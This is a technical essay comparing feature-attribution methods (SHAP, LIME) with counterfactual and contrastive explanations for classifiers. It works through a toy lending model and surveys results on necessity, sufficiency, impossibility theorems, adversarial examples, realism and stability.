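J, S and P each get 15/64, or about 0.23, so the irrelevant feature has the largest absolute value. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree with the same property, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes/no models with arbitrarily many features.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* argues that an irrelevant feature plays no part in setting or changing the prediction. It therefore rejects the defence that N's negative SHAP value correctly counts against her because new customers are less likely to be approved.

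SHAP's axioms support another defence. One axiom, as Ferrara states it, requires a feature to get zero if it never changes the output for any input, and interventional values satisfy it. N changes the output for new customers without savings, so the axiom doesn't require its value to be zero. The critics mean that N is irrelevant to this decision, whereas the axiom concerns features that are irrelevant to the whole model. SHAP's value for N correctly measures how much being new shifts the expected output, averaged over what else one might know. It becomes misleading if someone reads the ranking as a list of reasons for the approval.

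Choosing another baseline doesn't reliably solve the problem. If the baseline is a new customer with none of the other three features, N gets 0 and the rest get 1/3 each, as the critics would want. But with the all-zero baseline for the first lender, the guarantor feature G also got 0, although it belongs to both of the applicant's abductive explanations.

The critics have since narrowed their objection to the function v that SHAP uses to score sets of features, and no longer blame Shapley's rule for dividing the total. *The Explanation Game* (2025) makes this argument and proposes a replacement for v. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) develops the resulting "corrected SHAP scores". The narrower objection is close to Sundararajan and Najmi's point that Shapley's axioms don't determine v.

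One function v that removes the conflict gives a set of features the value 1 if the set is sufficient and 0 otherwise. N then gets 0, and J, S and P get 1/3 each. For the first lender, L and D get 1/6 each and G gets 2/3, the same values that SHAP gave after the lender coded "no guarantor" as 1. However, *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of model. A score that is zero for exactly the irrelevant features could be used to decide this, so it is also hard to compute in general.

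### Degrees of sufficiency and necessity

An explanation that guarantees the class for every input may need too many features to be readable. A probabilistic explanation only needs features that keep the class the same for a large enough share of inputs. For the first lender, if all eight inputs are equally common, "no guarantor" leads to rejection 75% of the time. It is therefore enough on its own at a threshold of 75%, but at 100% the explanation must also include late payments or debt. Marques-Silva describes this as trading rigour for smaller explanations.

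Watson and colleagues' 2021 measures of sufficiency and necessity are also probabilities, based on how often a factor and a class occur together. Judea Pearl's counterfactual versions ask instead what would happen to people if the factor changed:

- **Necessity:** among people with the factor who got the outcome, how many would not have got it without the factor?
- **Sufficiency:** among people with neither the factor nor the outcome, how many would get the outcome if they acquired the factor?

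| Factor | Necessity for rejection | Sufficiency for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| No guarantor | 1 | 3/4 |

Half of the rejected applicants with late payments would get the loan without them, while the other half also have debt and would still be rejected. Our applicant has debt, so removing only her late payments wouldn't help her. The figure of 1/2 describes her group as a whole and would change if the mix of applicants did. Like most counterfactual searches, these calculations ignore any effect that changing one feature has on the others.

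### Sufficient pixels and sufficient concepts

Solvers can't yet handle large image classifiers, so *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) defines explanations by masking pixels and running the network. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the class when all the others are replaced with a fixed value. A necessary explanation is a minimal set of pixels that changes the class when masked. The method needs only query access and takes about six seconds per image on the ResNet50 network.

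The sufficient explanation is the same as a pertinent positive, so it is also empty if the classifier already assigns the class to a fully masked image. Kelly and Chockler give an example in which a small set of pixels from a photograph of a ladybird suffices for the class "ladybug", but restoring 10 or 20 more pixels from the same photograph changes the class to "eft", a young newt. They prove that causal explanations in their setting are equivalent to abductive ones. This equivalence can hold only for explanations that preserve the class under every allowed masking, which the ladybird's pixels do not.

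A complete explanation is both sufficient and necessary. In a photograph that ResNet50 classified as a washbasin with 60% confidence, a tiny sufficient set of pixels kept the class, but with only 4% confidence. Sufficiency can thus mean very little when the class only has to rank first. The complete set raised confidence to about 76%, and hiding it made ResNet50 classify the rest of the image as a "toilet seat". Reproducing the original 60% required 82% of the image. The definitions are exact, but the algorithms approximate them, so a given set of pixels may not be minimal.

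Pixels also mean little to most people. Canizales and colleagues apply the same definitions to concepts such as "harbour" and "forest", which they erase from the network's internal representation of an image. In one of their examples, "harbour" alone was sufficient for the class "ship". A full check would have to try every combination of the remaining concepts. They assume instead that restoring a concept never moves the prediction away from the original class, so they need only one run of the network's final part. The ladybird example shows that the corresponding assumption fails for pixels. For concepts, their guarantee depends on this assumption, which they support with experiments but do not prove. Erasing one concept may also disturb others.

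### Which requirements conflict

Amgoud and Cooper bring the same concern for exact definitions to counterfactuals. They divide them into two forms. A necessary reason names part of the input: "if it had not been hot, the decision would have been different". A sufficient reason names new values: "if it had been mild, the decision would have been different". Their theorem lists seven combinations of requirements that no method can meet for every model and input. All seven include the requirement that every question gets an answer:

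| Further requirements | Why they conflict |
|---|---|
| Non-empty answers; only values shared by everyone in the class | Approved applicants have no value in common |
| Only values from the input; any change to all of them changes the class | Some inputs have no such set of values |
| Only new values; nobody with those values has the original class | An approved applicant with L, D and G all present has no such answer |
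| Non-empty answers; only values from the input; only new values | No value can be both |
| Only values from the input; putting them into the input changes the class | They are already there |
| Non-empty answers; the same for everyone in a class; only values from the input | Two approved applicants can differ in every feature |
| Non-empty answers; the same for everyone in a class; only new values | Between them, those two applicants have every value |

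The conflict in the second row can arise only if a feature has more than two values. In Amgoud and Cooper's example, when it is freezing, a classifier recommends the cinema to someone whose favourite activity is reading. It would recommend the beach on a hot day, but still the cinema on a mild day. Changing the weather from freezing therefore doesn't guarantee a different recommendation, and neither does changing the favourite activity or both features.

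The last two rows matter to anyone who wants one explanation for a whole class. The lender approves one applicant with none of the three features and another with all three, so no non-empty list of values can describe both applicants or contain only values that both lack.

Amgoud and Cooper place CEM among the distance-based counterfactual methods. This fits the PNs, since adding a PN always changes the class, but it doesn't cover the PPs. Their formula for distance-based methods also always returns an answer. Because CEM allows only additions, it has no PN for any of the four applicants with a guarantor, so it fails the requirement that every question gets an answer.

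They conclude that necessary reasons suit people better when they exist, because one short statement covers every alternative value. They base this on earlier psychological work showing that people like concise explanations, not on a test of their own five types. Necessary reasons will rarely exist for numerical features. For example, "If your income had not been £30,000" would be a necessary reason only if an income of £30,001 also changed the decision.

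## Do attribution scores show what would change the decision?

With an all-zero baseline, SHAP assigned half the attribution to the applicant's late payments, half to her debt, and none to her lack of a guarantor. Finding a guarantor would get her the loan, while clearing only the late payments or only the debt would not, but she might conclude the opposite from these scores.

In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) argue that this is a general weakness of importance weights, including those of LIME and SHAP. They say such weights explain a model's score, not the decision made with it. A bank may lend to someone with a high risk of default if the interest rate is high enough, so a feature can strongly affect the predicted risk without affecting the decision. The three also argue that even weights computed for the decision would be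 insufficient, because such weights don't show which changes would alter it.

Their alternative extends Martens and Provost's word-removal method to any kind of data. It replaces feature values with chosen ones, such as the averages, instead of deleting words, and looks for a minimal set of replacements that changes the decision.

### Different rules with the same SHAP values

The counterexamples of Fernández-Loría and colleagues use three yes/no features, A, B and C. All three are present in the input, their base values are 0, and the decision is positive if the score is at least 1. Suppose the score is

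A + B + 10AC + 10BC

The input scores 22, of which SHAP attributes 6 each to A and B and 10 to C. Yet C never affects the decision. If A or B is present, the score is at least 1 without C, and if both are absent, the score is 0 with or without C.

Applying SHAP to the decision, coded as 0 or 1, corrects this error. A and B now get 0.5 each and C gets 0. However, two other rules produce exactly the same values:

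| The decision is positive if | SHAP values of A, B and C | Smallest sets whose removal changes it |
|---|---|---|
| A or B is present | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | A and B together |
| A and B are both present | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | A alone; B alone |
| all three are present, or exactly one of A and B is present without C | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | A alone; B alone; C alone |

Under the last rule, C gets a score of 0 even though removing it reverses the decision. In two of the six possible orders, C is added last and raises the output from 0 to 1. In two others, it is added second and lowers the output from 1 to 0. In the remaining two, it is added first and changes nothing, so the average is 0.

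The lender applies the rule "A or B" to applicants without a guarantor. Our applicant can't tell from SHAP's values alone whether she has to clear both marks or just one.

The method of Fernández-Loría and colleagues would show her that she has to clear both, but if every replacement value is 0, it too would miss the guarantor. Her G is already 0, so replacing it with 0 changes nothing. The method finds the guarantor only if someone sets the replacement value of G to 1.

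### The same problem in loan data

Fernández-Loría and colleagues found similar cases in real data. They trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans and simulated a lender that refuses anyone with a predicted risk of default above 23%. When they applied SHAP to the decision, the loan amount ranked first for all four refused applicants they examined. One of these applicants had six counterfactual explanations and another had 15, but the only one they shared was to ask for an average amount.

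For the applicant with 15 explanations, they then allowed only income and the loan amount to vary. SHAP gave each feature a score of 0.5, and setting either one to its average would have led to approval. With a cut-off 2.5 percentage points lower, the applicant would have needed both changes to be approved, but SHAP would still have given each feature 0.5.

The feature that a counterfactual identified as the reason for a refusal depended on the values used to replace the applicant's own, much as SHAP scores depend on the baseline. The applicant with six explanations had asked for $16,122 more than the average loan, so the amount alone explained the refusal. When the researchers replaced averages with the values they would expect of similar approved applicants, the loan was only $123 too large, and the only explanation left was an income $32,568 lower than expected.

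In another example, a charity's system multiplied each household's predicted probability of donating by the predicted amount, and sent letters to the households with the highest results. For one household, the size of past gifts had a negative SHAP value in the model that predicted the amount, but it appeared in all six counterfactual explanations for sending the letter. This supports the distinction between scores and decisions, but it doesn't test SHAP on decisions, because the SHAP values were computed for the two models separately.

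### Was attribution meant to find such changes?

One can reply that attribution scores have a different purpose. Fernández-Loría and colleagues agree that their argument doesn't count against importance weights, which weren't designed to explain decisions. The applicant's values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 correctly divide the difference between her output and that of someone with no marks and no guarantor. Isa and colleagues go further and hold that measures of counterfactual quality don't apply to LIME and SHAP, because these methods produce no alternative inputs.

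This reply defends the methods, but not people who over-interpret the scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as showing that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. Whether such interpretations are usually reliable has to be tested empirically.

### Testing the top-ranked features

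Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, tested how often changing the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest would change the class. They call a feature necessary to the extent that changing it alone changes the class, and sufficient to the extent that the class stays the same when all the other features may change.

One argument is that counterfactual methods look for necessary features, while attribution methods favour sufficient ones. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) cites the related result that each term in Shapley's average measures a feature's sufficiency relative to a particular set of other features.

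Even in a very simple model, changing a feature with a low attribution score can change the decision. Suppose the class is 1 if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, and both features are 1. LIME and SHAP give x₁ most of the attribution because its coefficient is larger. But the sum is 0.55, only just above the threshold, so lowering x₂ to 0.49 also changes the class.

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues used 200 random test inputs from data on income, LendingClub loans and German credit. They used DiCE and the search method of Wachter and colleagues to look for one to eight counterfactuals that changed only the feature ranked first, second or third. They measured necessity as the share of these attempts that produced a distinct, valid counterfactual.

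On the German credit data, none of the top three features had a necessity above 50%, and their necessity was often below 30%. Even changing all three together didn't always produce a counterfactual, although changing the features outside the top three almost always did. The LendingClub data include a loan grade assigned by the company, which LIME ranked first for 98% of inputs and SHAP for 73%. Changing LIME's top feature in these data nearly always produced one counterfactual, but the success rate fell as the number of counterfactuals requested rose.

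Some of these figures are low because of how the test works. There are seven loan grades, so changing only the grade can produce at most six distinct counterfactuals, and a request for eight can't score above 75%. A yes/no feature can produce only one. The German credit comparison also compares a single feature with 17 others that can all change at once. The researchers acknowledge that the number of features probably contributed to the difference.

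Sufficiency was close to zero on the income and German credit data, and below 20% for the loan grade with DiCE. Sufficiency is a very demanding test for a single feature. None of the three features in the lender example would pass, because she could still add a guarantor if the late payments or the debt were held fixed, and could still clear both marks if the missing guarantor were held fixed. Holding all the top-ranked features fixed together gave similarly low results, which is stronger evidence that a short list of top features does not guarantee the class.

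Features with higher ranks still generally had higher necessity, with one exception in LIME's ranking for the income data. This is consistent with a high rank making a feature a better candidate for a change, but it doesn't show that changing the feature will change the decision.

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues also built a ranking from counterfactuals by counting how often each feature changed. On the German credit data, the number of existing credits and the number of dependants came top in DiCE's ranking for 98% of inputs, but LIME ranked them 13th and 18th. However, the scores from Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual search agreed more with LIME's and SHAP's than with DiCE's, so the disagreement isn't simply between attribution and counterfactual methods. DiCE deliberately varies its counterfactuals, so it changes features that a search for the closest one would leave unchanged.

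These tests did not include CEM. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues considered IBM's AI Explainability 360 toolkit, which includes CEM, but chose DiCE because it lets users specify which features may change. Isa and colleagues' 2026 comparison also leaves out CEM. It covers DiCE, FACE, a version of Wachter and colleagues' search, and NICE, which copies values from a similar training example.

### Turning a ranking into a counterfactual

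A ranking can also guide a search, provided that someone checks each step against the model. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, did this with LIME and SHAP:

1. Rank the features present in the input by their weights.
2. Remove the top feature and query the classifier.
3. If the class is unchanged, remove the next feature as well, and continue until the class changes or 30 features are gone.

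LIME gives late payments and debt equal weights for the lender's applicant, which leads to the right pair of removals after two queries. Like Martens and Provost's search, the procedure can't find the guarantor.

Ramon and colleagues compared the two hybrids with the direct search of Martens and Provost on 13 datasets, ten of which recorded behaviour such as films watched or pages liked and three of which contained text. They trained a linear and a nonlinear model on each. The direct search stopped after 50 rounds or its first explanation, and LIME and SHAP used 5,000 samples. The table gives the average share of inputs for which each method found an explanation of at most 30 features:

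| Model | Direct search | LIME ranking | SHAP ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 99.0% | 98.5% | 97.2% |
| Nonlinear | 88.5% | 91.8% | 89.3% |

With linear models, all three methods gave explanations of the same median size on every dataset. With nonlinear models, the results varied. For predicting gender from Facebook likes, the direct search explained 70% of inputs with a median of four features, while LIME's ranking explained 93% with a median of three. For predicting gender from the Libimseti data, the direct search needed a median of two features, compared with about four for LIME and five for SHAP.

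The direct search was usually the fastest, with a median time below one second on every dataset. But it took longer to find larger explanations, up to 212 seconds in one case, whereas the hybrids never took more than nine seconds. The direct search also did badly when removing any single feature left the score unchanged, because it then had to choose the next step at random. LIME and SHAP avoid this problem by removing several features at once when they draw samples. On the fraud data, though, SHAP gave every feature a weight of zero for many of the larger inputs until the researchers raised the number of samples to 7,000.

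Ramon and colleagues recommended the LIME hybrid as the best all-round choice, even though two of them had invented the direct search. Their result shows that attributions help identify which removals change the class, but not that the weights alone are enough, because the hybrids query the model after every removal. The MACEM tests reset all of LIME's positive features at once without this check, and most of the resulting "pertinent negatives" failed.

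SHAP is slower than a counterfactual search when there are thousands of features. In another test by Fernández-Loría and colleagues, running SHAP five times for each of 500 Facebook users took about an hour, while finding one counterfactual for each took 15 seconds, so SHAP was almost 50 times slower per run. For a 34-year-old whom a model had mistaken for someone over 50, the five runs agreed on only one of the top three liked pages, Paul McCartney's. Removing either that like or the one for Elvis Presley would have been enough to change the decision.

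### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some attributions can't reliably show how a model responds to a change in one feature. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the output minus its average over the baseline inputs, as in Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

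SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. LIME isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

Completeness can give a feature the same attribution in two models even when a small change to that feature would have opposite effects. Suppose two lenders' models use only income, and both give a 20% chance of approval at the baseline of £20,000 and 60% at an applicant's income of £50,000. Completeness requires the attribution of income to be 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 in both models. But at £55,000, one model's estimate could rise to 70% while the other's falls to 50%, so a slightly higher income would help the applicant with one lender and hurt with the other.

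The general proof works in the same way. For any attribution and any behaviour near the input, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both, by adjusting its output further away. Linearity ensures that this also works when there are other features. The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the question concerns.
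- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a simple piecewise linear function outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Now take any rule that looks only at the attribution and guesses which of two behaviours the model has. Its specificity is the lowest probability of a correct guess over all models with one behaviour, and its sensitivity is the lowest over all models with the other. The theorem states that

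specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule is guaranteed to beat guessing. This holds both for judging whether increasing a feature raises the score and for judging whether the score depends on the feature at all near the input.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and real models might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed individual features by up to 10% of their range in either direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing on both questions. LIME and gradients did better on some simple tables, but no method beat guessing on images. These tests measured small changes in the score, not whether the class changed, so they are weaker evidence about the large edits that Ramon and colleagues made.

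Attributions do identify the behaviour of a linear model. For small enough changes, a gradient is enough to answer the question perfectly, because it doesn't depend on a distant baseline. Someone may also know more about the model than the theorem assumes. Anyone with query access can change the feature and look at the result, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. The success of the hybrids is consistent with the theorem because they use attributions to choose what to test and queries to get the answer.

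*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), a paper on crediting groups of features, argues that the theorem is less surprising than it may seem, since we should expect a simple sum to describe a highly nonlinear model badly. The paper proves its own impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and a positive result for attributions to whole groups. Group scores would suit the lender's applicant, because her late payments and debt matter only as a pair unless she finds a guarantor.

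### Using a counterfactual as SHAP's baseline

The income example fails because the baseline is far from the change the applicant is considering. One way to combine the two approaches is to use a counterfactual as the baseline. Attribution then explains the difference between the applicant and a version of her that the lender would approve.

The closest counterfactual for the lender's applicant is (1, 1, 1), which adds a guarantor and keeps everything else. The model outputs 0 there and 1 for her actual application, (1, 1, 0). SHAP replaces the baseline's values with hers, one feature at a time. Her late payments and debt are the same in both applications, so replacing them never changes the output. Removing the guarantor raises it from 0 to 1 in every order:

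φ_L = 0, φ_D = 0, φ_G = 1

The guarantor gets the whole credit. The all-zero baseline used earlier is also a counterfactual, the one in which she clears both her late payments and her debt. SHAP's two sets of values therefore correspond to her two ways of getting the loan. If the background contains both counterfactuals in equal numbers, SHAP averages the results:

| Measure | L | D | G |
|---|---|---|---|
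| SHAP, baseline (0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| SHAP, baseline (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SHAP, both baselines | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Share of the two counterfactuals that change the feature | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Changing this feature alone gets the loan | no | no | yes |

The averaged values rank the guarantor first, but only the separate counterfactuals still show that late payments and debt have to change together.

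When SHAP explains the predicted class, using a counterfactual as the baseline adds little information beyond the counterfactual itself. If the counterfactual changes k features and every change is necessary, undoing any one of them restores the original class. The first feature SHAP restores therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over all orders gives each feature 1/k. The shares can differ only if SHAP explains a score that changes gradually instead of the class.

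Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, develop this idea for scores. They take an input and a counterfactual found by another method, and divide the change in score among the features that differ. Part of that change may come from an interaction, which occurs only when several features change. Shapley's rule divides each interaction equally among the features involved. Aumann-SHAP instead breaks each feature's change into small steps and applies Shapley's rule to the steps, so a feature that contributes more to the interaction over these steps gets more credit.

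For example, if the score is x₁²x₂ and both features rise from 0 to 1, changing either one alone has no effect, so Shapley's rule gives each half of the total change. As the move is split into smaller steps, Aumann-SHAP's shares approach 2/3 for x₁ and 1/3 for x₂, because the score is more sensitive to x₁ along the way.

On the German credit data, this changed the order of the features for 12.3% of inputs. The result could help someone decide which part of a plan matters most to the score, but it depends on the starting counterfactual and doesn't show whether completing only part of the plan would get the loan.

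### What would settle the dispute

Both sides can accept how attribution scores are calculated, but they disagree about what the scores are for. Experiments can settle only the practical part of that disagreement. A useful experiment would run SHAP, counterfactual search and CEM on the same model, with the same permitted changes and number of queries. It would count how often each method's proposed change altered the predicted class and how many features the change involved. Comparing the results with those from randomly chosen feature sets of the same size would show how much the rankings contribute, and testing on models with known rules would reveal the alternatives each method missed.

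The experiment would also have to test attribution alone separately from attribution followed by queries. If SHAP values alone predicted class changes on new models about as well as tested counterfactuals did, the objection of Fernández-Loría and colleagues would matter little in practice. If the values helped only by guiding further queries, as in Ramon and colleagues' results, they would be useful for finding an explanation of the decision but would not explain it well on their own.

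## Are the explanations realistic and stable?

A change that reverses the decision when tested shows a fact about the model, but that fact may be strange. For example, a few stray dots can make a network read a handwritten 0 as a 5. Attackers look for such alterations, known as adversarial examples, using much the same mathematics as CEM. Explanations can also be unstable, changing when the method is run again, when it is applied to a similar applicant or when the model is retrained.

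### CEM and attacks on classifiers

An attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner minimises c·ℓ(x′) + d(x, x′), where ℓ is low once the altered input x′ has the class the attacker wants, and d is its distance from the original. CEM's search for a pertinent negative (PN) has the same two parts plus the optional autoencoder term. Dhurandhar and colleagues present CEM as an adaptation of attack methods with two differences. Attacks may add and delete features at the same time, while CEM only adds them for a PN and only deletes them for a pertinent positive (PP). The PP search also looks for features that are enough to keep the class.

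The addition-only rule doesn't exclude adversarial examples. The dots around the 0, an example from Freiesleben's *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020), only add ink to an empty background, so they would satisfy CEM's rule for a PN. The autoencoder is a better safeguard because it penalises images unlike the training data. PPs differ from attacks because the PP search has a different aim, but this doesn't apply to PNs.

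### What separates a reason from a trick

Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but thought that attacks used less suitable distances and often produced impossible inputs. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) rejected both distinctions, arguing that a poorly chosen distance still gives a possible explanation and that attacks also work on real objects. They consider adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations formally equivalent, and say the difference is in what the features mean to people. An applicant understands "less debt", but nobody can make sense of a slightly brighter pixel. On this view, explaining a deep network requires interpreting its hidden layers.

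Freiesleben replies with a thought experiment. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class to every input that has one. It still has counterfactuals, since some 9 will be the closest image to a given 3, but nobody can fool it. The two concepts must therefore differ, and he defines them as follows:

- A counterfactual is an input with a different class that is as close as possible to the original.
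- An adversarial is an input with a different class that lies within some chosen distance of the original and that the model classifies wrongly.

In his loan example, an ordinary counterfactual is that the applicant would have been approved with a higher salary and one fewer loan. She could also get the loan by claiming to own two more pets than she does. The bank is unlikely to check, and the claim doesn't change her ability to repay.

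His definition explains why the same search tends to produce sensible explanations for tabular data but misclassified inputs for images. Training images cover only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and examples of different classes lie far apart. The closest input that the network assigns to a different class is therefore likely to be one it never learned to classify. Tabular data has fewer features with simpler relations between them, so a small change more often leads to a case that the model classifies correctly.

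Applying the definition to a loan requires knowing the correct decision. If people with late payments, high debt and a guarantor usually repay, adding a guarantor is a sound counterfactual for the applicant. If they usually default, the same change is also an adversarial example. The applicant can't find out which is true by querying the model, and she has no records of other borrowers.

A change that fools the network can also help explain its decision. If adding dots makes the network read a 0 as a 5, the absence of those dots is part of why it read the original as a 0. A developer looking for faults would want this explanation most. A counterfactual can still describe the model accurately when misclassification makes it bad advice about the world.

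Freiesleben also requires a counterfactual to be as close as possible to the original input, because unnecessary changes can mislead. If a search returns an approved application that differs from the original in income and gender, when the change in income would have been enough, the applicant may conclude that the lender discriminated against her. This concern applies to CEM because searches like its own only approximate the smallest change, so one should check whether undoing each part of the change restores the original class.

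### How similar the two kinds of search are in practice

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the searches mathematically. Suppose that near the input the score is linear, f(x) = w·x + b, and that distance is the ordinary straight-line distance. The shortest move that brings the score to a target s is then

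δ = (s − f(x))·w / ‖w‖²

With s = 0, this is also the step taken by DeepFool, an attack that moves an input to the decision boundary. For example, let w = (2, 1) and let the score be −5. Both methods change the features by (2, 1), which raises the score by 2·2 + 1·1 = 5. (Pawelczyk and colleagues print a specific positive weight for the distance penalty at which Wachter and colleagues' search hits the target exactly. By their own formula for the solution, this happens only as the weight shrinks to zero.)

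Whether the counterfactual matches DeepFool's result depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues preferred a scaled sum of absolute differences. If both features have the same scale, changing only the first by 2.5 also raises the score by 5, and the distance is 2.5, compared with 3 for DeepFool's change. The two results then differ.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the methods on data about bail, income and credit. They used straight-line distance and allowed every feature to change, which removed two of the usual differences between explanations and attacks. They then compared how each pair of methods ranked features by how much to change them, using a correlation where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. For the bail and income data, methods of the same type had correlations of 0.90 to 1.00. With neural networks, the correlation between a method that follows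 the gradient and one that searches for realistic inputs was only 0.63 to 0.74. Whether a method searches for realistic inputs therefore affected its results more than whether it was designed for explanation or attack.

### Measuring realism

At first, the only evidence that CEM's autoencoder makes explanations more realistic was visual. In the 2018 pictures, the pertinent positives found with the autoencoder contained all the pixels of those found without it, plus others. They looked more like digits but were less minimal.

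Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, took measurements. For each digit they trained an autoencoder on images of that digit alone. If a 5 has been changed so that the classifier reads a 3, the autoencoder for 3s should reconstruct the result better than the one for 5s. Their main measure divides the first reconstruction error by the second, so a ratio above 1 means that the image still looks more like the original digit. The table gives averages over 1,500 searches per row:

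| Objective | Ratio | Seconds per search |
|---|---|---|
| CEM's, without the autoencoder | 1.56 | 13.1 |
| CEM's, with the autoencoder | 1.36 | 8.4 |
| Prototype instead of the autoencoder | 1.16 | 3.1 |
| Prototype and autoencoder | 1.21 | 2.3 |
| Prototype, without the term that rewards a new class | 1.10 | 1.9 |

The autoencoder helped, but less than the prototype. CEM's autoencoder is trained on all the digits together, so a slightly altered 5 still scores as a good image even when the classifier labels it a 3. A prototype pulls the image towards the new class specifically. Even so, every average ratio is above 1, so the typical "3" made from a 5 was still closer to a 5 than to a 3.

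These searches could darken pixels as well as brighten them, so they were tests of CEM's objective without its addition-only rule. The measure also favours prototypes somewhat, because it gives better scores to results closer to images of the new class, and the prototype term is designed to move results closer to those images. On breast-cancer records from only 19 patients, with prototypes taken from nearby examples instead of an encoder, the ratio fell from 2.07 to 0.94.

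More realistic counterfactuals changed more of the input. Van Looveren and Klaise defend this with an example about house prices. A model might value a house above £500,000 if it had more bedrooms and the same floor area, but few houses in that price range look like that. To a buyer, a larger house with more bedrooms would be a more sensible comparison. However, only the sparse counterfactual shows that adding bedrooms alone changes the model's prediction. A method that returns only plausible inputs may therefore hide faults from someone checking the model.

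### Counterfactuals without support in the data

In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) use the training data to test whether a counterfactual is realistic. They call it justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without crossing a decision boundary. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region where the model predicts that class but which contains no correctly classified training example of it.

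With query access to the model and a copy of its training data, one can check for such pockets approximately:

1. Find the closest training example that the model correctly puts in another class, and sample many points no farther from the input than that example.
2. Keep the points with the example's class and link those that are close together.
3. Treat any group linked to the example as justified.
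4. For the other groups, widen the search to more distant examples until a group connects to one or stops growing.

Between 29% and 81% of the inputs had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby, depending on the data and the model. The highest figure was for a random forest that predicted reoffending, for which an average of 26.6% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. For Boston house prices, 63% of inputs had an unjustified counterfactual nearby with a random forest, compared with 29% with a support vector machine, which has smoother boundaries.

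A pocket of unjustified counterfactuals matters only if a search returns a point inside it. Laugel and colleagues therefore ran three search methods on inputs where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Of the counterfactuals they returned, 84% to 100% were justified on the housing and reoffending data, but only 63% to 70% on a small dataset of iris flowers. These were the most vulnerable inputs, so the share for an average input is probably higher. The experiments didn't include CEM.

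A justified counterfactual may still be a poor one, because the path linking it to a training example may be long and winding, and that example may be very different from it. Logistic regression has no unjustified counterfactuals, however badly it fits the data. Laugel and colleagues also report that adversarial examples appeared to be justified in their ongoing experiments. If so, this test can identify predictions without support in the data but can't distinguish useful explanations from adversarial examples.

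Unrealistic inputs are a problem for LIME and SHAP too. A counterfactual at least shows the reader the unrealistic input, whereas an attribution combines the results for many such inputs into a single number.

### Repeated runs and similar applicants

The applicant's SHAP values show how sampling can change a ranking. With the all-zero baseline, her late payments and her debt each have an exact value of 0.5. Suppose a program estimates these values from 25 random orders of the features. The estimate for late payments is then the share of orders in which they come before the debt. Its typical error is 0.1, so one run might give 0.6 for late payments and 0.4 for debt. Because 25 is odd, every run ranks one feature above the other, and two runs give different rankings half the time. Sampling more orders brings both estimates closer to 0.5 but doesn't stop the ranking from changing. Fernández-Loría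 and colleagues found this kind of instability when they ran SHAP repeatedly on Facebook data. Exact methods such as TreeExplainer avoid it.

Similar ties occur in counterfactual searches. Late payments and debt are equally good choices for the applicant's PP, so the starting point or a rounding error can determine which one she is shown. A small difference between two people can also have a large effect. If the smallest change that would get one person a loan is earning £5,000 more, and the next smallest is owing £5,001 less, a slight difference in debt switches the advice from earning more to owing less. Both pieces of advice can still be true, whereas LIME coefficients that change from run to run can't all be the best fit to the same neighbourhood.

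Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Invariant Explanations*, are most concerned about changes of sign. It makes little sense to tell one applicant to raise her salary and another with a very similar profile to lower his. They measure how consistent the signs are over m explanations of d features:

Υ = (1/md) Σᵢ |Σⱼ sgn(wⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾)|

Here wⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the weight of feature i in explanation j, and sgn is 1 for a positive weight and −1 for a negative one. If a feature is positive in three of four runs and negative in one, its signs add up to 2, and dividing by 4 gives 0.5. If a second feature is positive in all four, its value is 1, and Υ is the average of the two, 0.75. The explanations could come from repeated runs for one person or from several similar people.

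Different methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same decision, which Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named the disagreement problem in 2022. Some disagreement is harmless, because SHAP values computed with different baselines measure contributions relative to different reference points. Agreement doesn't prove that explanations are accurate. LIME and SHAP with the all-zero baseline both gave the applicant's late payments and debt equal credit, and neither gave any to the missing guarantor. People who control a model can also deliberately make both attributions and counterfactuals misleading.

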